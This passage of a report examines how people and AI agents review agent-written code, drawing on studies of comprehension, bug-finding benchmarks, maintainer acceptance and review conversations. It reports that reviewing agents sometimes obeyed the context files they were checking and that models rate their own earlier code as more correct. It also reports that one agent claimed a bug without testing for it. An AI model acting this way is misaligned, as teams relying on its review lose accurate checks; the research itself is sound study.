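The low scores in both groups matter more for supervision than the difference between them. All 48 attempts passed every acceptance test within the time limit, yet the developers who directed the work earned little more than a third of the points on questions about it, even with the code available. The questions have no established passing mark, and Claude Opus 5, a model, graded the answers with no human check. Even so, passing the acceptance tests clearly didn't depend on thorough understanding. All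 eight developers with the diagram said they accepted at least some changes without really checking them.

### Why the results can't be compared with an agent's

The programs in these experiments were mostly very small. A person can keep a whole Java method or one-page game in mind, but not a million-line codebase. Three participants in the Java experiment saw little or no difference in how well they understood the two kinds of code, but expected a difference in larger programs. They are probably right, because catching up on months of unread changes takes far longer than rereading ten lines, but nobody has measured this over months.

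Many of the participants were students, and the AI models were old by late 2026 standards. The Java programmers used Qwen3-32B with its extended reasoning turned off, and the website builders used GPT-4.1. Oertel and colleagues note that a better model could change the result in either direction. If it makes fewer mistakes, people have less reason to look closely at its code, but the code may also be closer to what they expect and so easier to follow.

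None of the experiments gave an agent the same test as the people. Most of the tests would be poor measures of an agent's understanding, because recall is trivial with the files open and one short method is too small to show how well an agent understands a whole system.

The questions about Python-Markdown come closest to a fair comparison, because the developers could consult the project while answering. An agent could take the test under the same conditions, in either the session that made the changes or a fresh one, and there are already 16 sets of human answers to compare it with. Humans would need to grade the agent's answers, since a model might favour another model's way of explaining things. The developers had first seen the library's code less than two hours earlier, so an agent that outscored them might still know less about it than a long-standing maintainer.

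## What human reviewers add to the checking of agent-written code

In the comprehension experiments, developers approved working changes they could barely explain. Their review may still be useful, because teams use review to find defects, keep code in line with their conventions, spread knowledge of the system, and judge whether anyone wants the change, as well as to understand every line. An agent might do some of these jobs better than a supervisor but barely be able to do others.

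### The case against mandatory human review

Monperrus (2026), in *The End of Code Review*, argues that agents can now replace human reviewers for most changes. The argument has three steps:

1. Agents can serve every goal of review at lower cost. A person reads the changed lines, while an agent can also check the whole file, its history and all the tests. It can enforce naming and style, and explain each change to the team.
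2. Letting agents write code while people must review it is a dead end. An agent can produce hundreds of plausible lines that hide a subtle error, so people approve them because they look right and pass the tests. The faster agents write, the longer the queue for review becomes.
3. Human review costs as much as ever (10 to 15% of developers' working hours at large organisations), but its benefit shrinks as agents miss fewer defects.

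Monperrus would have a second, independent agent approve routine changes. People would step in when that agent is uncertain or the change is risky, for instance because it alters the architecture or touches regulated code. People would also review any change whose correctness depends on requirements that no agent has seen. This last exception could cover many changes. In the shop example, it includes the cancel button, because no agent knew that customers mostly wanted to correct an address.

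The paper draws on earlier research and contains no new experiment. Some of that research counts against its conclusion. Monperrus cites work at Microsoft to show that human reviewers seldom catch deep bugs, but that work found that review is valuable mainly for spreading knowledge and keeping code maintainable. If that is right, an agent that finds more bugs replaces the less valuable part of human review. Monperrus offers no evidence that people learn as much from an agent's explanations as from reviewing code themselves.

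### Defects that people catch and agents miss

The best evidence on defects comes from *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), which introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark of 1,000 changes to 98 open-source projects. Each change contained a bug that people later confirmed. In half of the changes, a human reviewer caught the bug before the merge, and in the other half it was found afterwards.

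The agent gets the repository as it stood at the time, the proposed change and its description, but nobody tells it that there is a bug. It lists its findings, most serious first, and three language models judge whether any of the top five matches the known bug. Claude Opus 5 did best.

| Bugs | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 5 | Either one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught before the merge | 100% | 79.6% | 100% |
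| Found after the merge | 0% | 64.2% | 64.2% |
| All | 50% | 71.9% | 82.1% |

The researchers chose bugs that people had either caught or missed in review, so the figures for people don't measure how good human reviewers are. The agent missed about one in five of the bugs that a person had caught, and found nearly two thirds of those that people had missed. A team that could have only one kind of reviewer would probably let through fewer bugs with the agent. Only five months earlier, the best score was 47.7%, from Claude Opus 4.6.

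These results support Monperrus's claim about finding defects, at least in open-source projects. But the benchmark doesn't count false alarms. Claude Opus 5 listed about six findings per change, and somebody has to work out which are real. Most of the changes also date from before agents wrote much code, so the results don't show whether a reviewing agent overlooks the same problems as the agent that wrote the code.

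Agents' scores fell by up to 25.5% on 800 similar tasks from two large repositories at one company. A reviewer could spot 46.1% of the bugs in the open-source projects from the changed lines alone, but only 22.8% of those in the company's repositories, where more of the bugs required knowledge of the project. This difference explained only a fifth of the drop. The models' familiarity with the open-source projects from training may explain some of the rest. A supervisor's private codebase is probably more like the company's repositories than the open-source projects.

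People and agents also tended to catch different bugs, with people doing better on maintainability problems and worse on severe bugs and reliability. Some of this difference may come from how the data were collected. Users report crashes, but hardly anyone outside a project complains about a confusing function, so maintainability problems would mostly enter the data through human review.

### What happens to review comments in practice

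*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code, from 300 open-source projects between 2022 and November 2025. Agents started 55.7% of them, nearly always about human-written code. More than 95% of the agents' comments proposed an improvement or reported a defect. Human reviewers did both too, but they also asked about the author's intentions, discussed tests and pointed to existing code the author could follow.

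Both kinds of reviewer could propose replacement code for the author to adopt.

| Measure | People | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions | 25,673 | 88,011 |
| Share adopted | 56.5% | 16.6% |
| Number adopted, roughly | 14,500 | 14,600 |
| Average change in lines of code | +0.087 | +0.241 |
| Average change in total complexity | -0.063 | +0.044 |

Agents and people contributed almost the same number of adopted suggestions. Agents had a far lower adoption rate because they also made about 73,000 suggestions that nobody adopted, compared with about 11,000 from people.

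Adoption is a poor measure of correctness. The researchers counted a suggestion as adopted if a later commit brought the line closer to the suggested code and the project merged the result. A correct suggestion therefore counts as a failure if the pull request is abandoned or if the suggestion leads the author to fix the problem in a different way.

The researchers read 383 unadopted suggestions that had received a reply to find out why developers had rejected them. The suggested code was wrong in 28.7% of these cases. In 24.0%, the developer applied a different fix, and in 11.2%, the developer claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers found no matching commit. So in about a third of the cases, the agent had apparently noticed something worth fixing. Most conversations that agents started got no reply, and some of those comments may have gone unread.

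Adoption rates can also overstate how often human reviewers are right. An author may accept a colleague's suggestion because that colleague decides whether to merge the change. The rates also depend on how adoption is measured. *Human-AI Synergy* compared suggestions with later code. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* (2026) instead classified developers' feedback on reviews by one agent, CodeRabbit, and found that they had accepted 36.4% of them.

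The increases in the last two rows of the table are tiny, and they may come from fixing bugs rather than from agents making the code worse. For example, adding a missing check for an empty order gives the code another line or two and another path. Agents addressed defects in 38% of their suggestions and people in only 2% of theirs, so the agents' suggestions should add more code even if they are all sound.

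Reviewing an agent's code also created work that had little to do with the code. Conversations were 11.8% longer when people reviewed code written by agents rather than by humans. In one, an agent offered to create a separate pull request but had no way to do so, and the reviewer later had to ask where it was.

### What maintainers refuse to merge

Maintainers require more from a patch than passing the tests. In March 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how much more. Four maintainers of three Python projects reviewed 296 agent-written patches for issues in SWE-bench Verified. Most of the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers decided whether to accept each patch or request changes, without knowing who or what had written it.

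The maintainers also judged 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR treats this as a reasonable maximum score and divides the agents' results by it. If maintainers accepted 34% of an agent's patches, its adjusted score would be 34 / 68, or 50%. After this adjustment, the maintainers' acceptance rate was still 24 percentage points below the agents' test pass rate. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the tests.

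Experienced maintainers approved only 68% of the changes that their own projects had once accepted. Standards may have changed since then, but some of the rejections must reflect ordinary disagreement between people who all know the code. A single reviewer's verdict is therefore a noisy basis for judging an agent.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for refusing patches. Some didn't properly solve the problem, some broke other code, and some were verbose or ignored the project's standards. The first two kinds of problem are defects that the maintainers caught after the tests had missed them. The mix of problems changed as models improved, and most of the progress between Claude 4 Opus and Claude 4.5 Sonnet was in code quality.

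METR warns against reading this as a limit on what agents can do. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their work after review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the complaints about style. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks. The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025.

Newer models are better, but a maintainer's approval is still hard to get. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark that the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score, 49.1%, in the comparison Anthropic published when it announced the model in November. FrontierCode's tasks and grading differ from METR's, so the two results can't show how much agents improved between the two tests.

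Conventions are a large part of what maintainers want, and Monperrus is right that agents can enforce many of them, especially those that are written down or obvious from the surrounding code. In the review conversations, the human suggestions that authors adopted most often (75.8%) passed on knowledge of the project, such as a renamed class or a local custom. Agents rarely made such suggestions. If a team writes these customs down, a reviewing agent can check for them, and the team also reduces its intent debt.

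### Who learns from a review

Monperrus relies on agents to spread knowledge by writing explanations when a change is merged. These explanations are easy to produce, but they teach only the people who read them, and they may be wrong, as the tests of agents' descriptions showed.

When one person reviews another's code, both can learn from it and remember what they learned. If an agent wrote the code, only the human reviewer is sure to remember anything after the session ends. If another agent reviews it, the change can reach customers without anyone learning how it works. This may be harmless for any one routine change, but cognitive debt builds up over many changes that each seemed too small to study.

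Monperrus accepts that without review, teams would lose some of the informal conversations through which people pick up unwritten knowledge, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to replace them. These might teach people more than a hurried review does, but they would also take some of the time that dropping review was meant to save.

Only 4 to 6% of people's opening comments in the 300 projects were meant to teach the author something, so we can't assume that human review now spreads much knowledge. Reviewers may learn more from reading the code than they pass on in comments, but none of these studies tested what they knew afterwards.

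### Whether anyone wants the change

Context files are a good place to study this kind of judgement, because no test can show whether a team needs a particular rule. In *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) examined 2,870 pull requests that changed such files in 2,246 open-source projects. They sorted the review comments by the concern each one raised, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it.

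| What the comment questioned | Share of people's comments | Share of agents' comments |
|---|---|---|
| Something the agent needs is missing | 24.6% | 5.4% |
| A statement about the project is wrong | 7.8% | 2.5% |
| The content is too obvious or empty to be useful | 5.6% | 0.4% |
| The rule or file shouldn't exist | 3.9% | 0.2% |
| The file conflicts with another source | 4.5% | 11.6% |
| Spelling, formatting or layout | 2.8% | 19.0% |

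Agents mostly compared the file with something else available to them, such as another file or the rules of spelling. Human reviewers more often asked what the file was for. One wondered whether AIs were meant to use a certain feature. Another thought a file did nothing useful because it only listed the project's dependencies.

The researchers then ran three agents on 446 of these pull requests, with access to the whole repository, and counted how many of the human reviewers' 1,912 concerns each agent also raised. Codex with GPT-5.5 raised 1.3%, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised 3.2%, and the open-source agent OpenCode raised 3.9%. Yang, He and Zhou conclude that agents are structurally blind to the concerns that need human judgement.

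Their own results give a reason to doubt this. OpenCode raised only two of the 76 human concerns about formatting (2.6%), barely more than the 2.2% it raised of those about whether content belonged in the file. Agents can obviously check formatting, so a lack of judgement can't explain the low rate there. Most of the pull requests also changed other files, and the agents' standard review commands may have concentrated on those. Nearly a third of Codex's reviews were very short dismissals that never discussed the instructions. The test therefore shows what agents raise by default, but they might do much better if asked directly whether each rule was true and necessary.

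Unlike a person, a reviewing agent may load a context file as its own instructions, and in several cases the agent obeyed the rules it was supposed to check. This problem is specific to context files.

But people have this advantage only when they read the file. No one substantively reviewed the context file in more than 70% of the pull requests. In a third of them, reviewers discussed other parts of the change and ignored the file. A mistaken rule can then affect every later session, even though a person who read it might have objected at once.

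### When agents review agents

Monperrus wants the reviewing agent to be independent of the one that wrote the code. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) supports this with its finding that models rate code as more correct and less risky when it appears as their own earlier output than when a user presents it in a new conversation.

Reviewing agents can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) asked five models, including GPT-4o, whether short Python functions met a written requirement. The models rejected many functions that the benchmarks labelled correct, and rejected more of them when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the experiment with six newer models and checked whether the functions labelled correct really were.

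| Models and labels | Correct code rejected, verdict only | Correct code rejected, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Farrag's models, after investigating disputed functions | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The lower two rows also include Java functions. Newer models did much better on the same labels, though other parts of the setup also changed. The rates then fell further because many of the rejections were justified. Farrag found real defects in 79 functions that had passed the stronger tests. The last row may be slightly too low because the search for defects concentrated on functions a model had rejected.

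Even a low rate of false rejection matters when most code is correct. Suppose agents submit 100 functions and 10 contain bugs. With the rates in the last row, a reviewer that explains its verdicts would catch almost all 10 and reject about five of the other 90, so roughly a third of its rejections would be mistakes. Acting on rejections automatically is risky, because 29% of the proposed fixes for correct functions failed the tests or didn't run.

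Access to tools doesn't guarantee better evidence. Farrag let Codex, with GPT-6.2 Astra, run code while it reviewed 300 functions. It used commands in 171 of the reviews, but in 168 of those it ran only its own replacement code, so it didn't test for the bug it claimed to have found.

Human reviewers can cause similar damage. Farrag cites an experiment in which agents broke correct work after being told it was faulty. A supervisor who misreads a function and complains about it may get worse code back.

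### Pairing one model with another

Using a different model as the reviewer doesn't reliably help either. LeadDev's *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (2026) reported that the wrong pairing can make code worse. Its figures come from an experiment in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), in which two models wrote and reviewed solutions to 116 programming problems of medium or high difficulty. The reviewer read the draft once, couldn't run it, and had to return a complete program.

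| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Failures fixed | Working programs broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 84.5% | 21 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 3 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 91.4% | 82.8% | 3 | 13 |

In this experiment, the reviewer's ability mattered more than whether it was a different model. GPT-5.5 improved its own drafts considerably but made Claude's worse. Xiang told LeadDev that the second case was like having a junior engineer rewrite a senior colleague's code. Even the best pairing did no better than Claude working alone, so a team with access to both models would have gained more by having Claude write the code from the start.

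The design probably exaggerates the harm, because a reviewer that must return a whole program can rewrite one that already works, whereas most reviewers can leave a comment instead. It may also exaggerate the benefit, because in one of the fixes Claude only removed formatting marks that had stopped the grader from reading the solution. The problems were self-contained puzzles, so the experiment didn't test knowledge of a large codebase.

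Supervisors who understand the code less well than the agent does should hesitate to rewrite it themselves. They can still ask the agent to demonstrate a behaviour, or reject a change for reasons unrelated to the code.

### How much people can review

Reviewers' time limits how much code they can check. An engineer who spent 10% of the week on review in 2024, the low end of the range Monperrus gives, would need four and a half weeks of work every week to read 45 times as much code at the same pace. The multiple comes from Anthropic's count of its own output and may not apply elsewhere, but even a quarter of that increase would take more than the engineer's whole week.

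Waiting times are harder to interpret. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) reports that, of five agents, Claude Code's pull requests waited longest for a first human review, with a median of 12.6 hours. Monperrus writes that reviews routinely took more than 24 hours before agents became common, so this wait doesn't prove there is a new bottleneck. The comparison also had review records for only 5.4% of Codex's pull requests and 51.2% of GitHub Copilot's. The median covers only reviewed pull requests, so it doesn't measure how many never got a review.

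People also contribute before review begins. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer the work or contribute to it, although AI wrote most of its production code. Agents there seldom completed a change alone, but this doesn't mean that reviewers found fault with 88% of the changes, because steering includes explaining the task and correcting the agent's plan.

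Having an agent review the code first may not save time. In their paper on CRBugBench, Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received reviews written by a language model. The reviews drew the developers' attention to the issues listed, and the developers found more minor problems but no additional serious ones. They also didn't finish any sooner.

Smaller changes would help both human and agent reviewers. The agents in CRBugBench missed more bugs in large changes and in changes that mixed code, tests and settings. People overlooked context files that arrived with other work. A supervisor could ask the agent to split its work into pieces that each do one thing, though this wouldn't reduce the total amount of code.

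### Which checks need which knowledge

A team can allocate its time more easily if it separates the checks that require knowledge of the code from those that require knowledge of the code's purpose, its users or the risks.

| Needs knowledge of the code | Needs knowledge of purpose, users or risk |
|---|---|
| Does the change give wrong results on unusual input? | Is this the behaviour that users need? |
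| Does it break another part of the program? | Is the feature worth maintaining? |
| Does it follow the written conventions? | Should this convention still apply? |
| Does the code already contain something that does this? | Which failures would be costly, and for whom? |
| Does the description match the change? | Who will answer for the change if it does harm? |

Agents are well suited to most of the checks in the left-hand column, provided that someone tests their findings. People should still review a sample of these checks, especially in private codebases, where agents did worse. Supervisors are better suited to the right-hand column, but mainly because they have information that the agent lacks. The exception is deciding who answers for a harmful change, because more information wouldn't make an agent accountable.

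Monperrus's plan depends on agents passing the right changes to people. An agent can flag a calculation it is unsure about, but it has no reason to flag a requirement it has no information about. In the shop, a reviewing agent could confirm that cancelled items return to stock and approve the feature with complete confidence. Instead of relying on the agent to flag changes, teams could decide in advance which parts of the system a person must always review, such as payments or anything that contacts the warehouse.

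The two kinds of check also depend on each other. A supervisor may know what the warehouse charges, but to stop a costly change they must also learn, from the code or an accurate report, that the change affects the half-hourly job.
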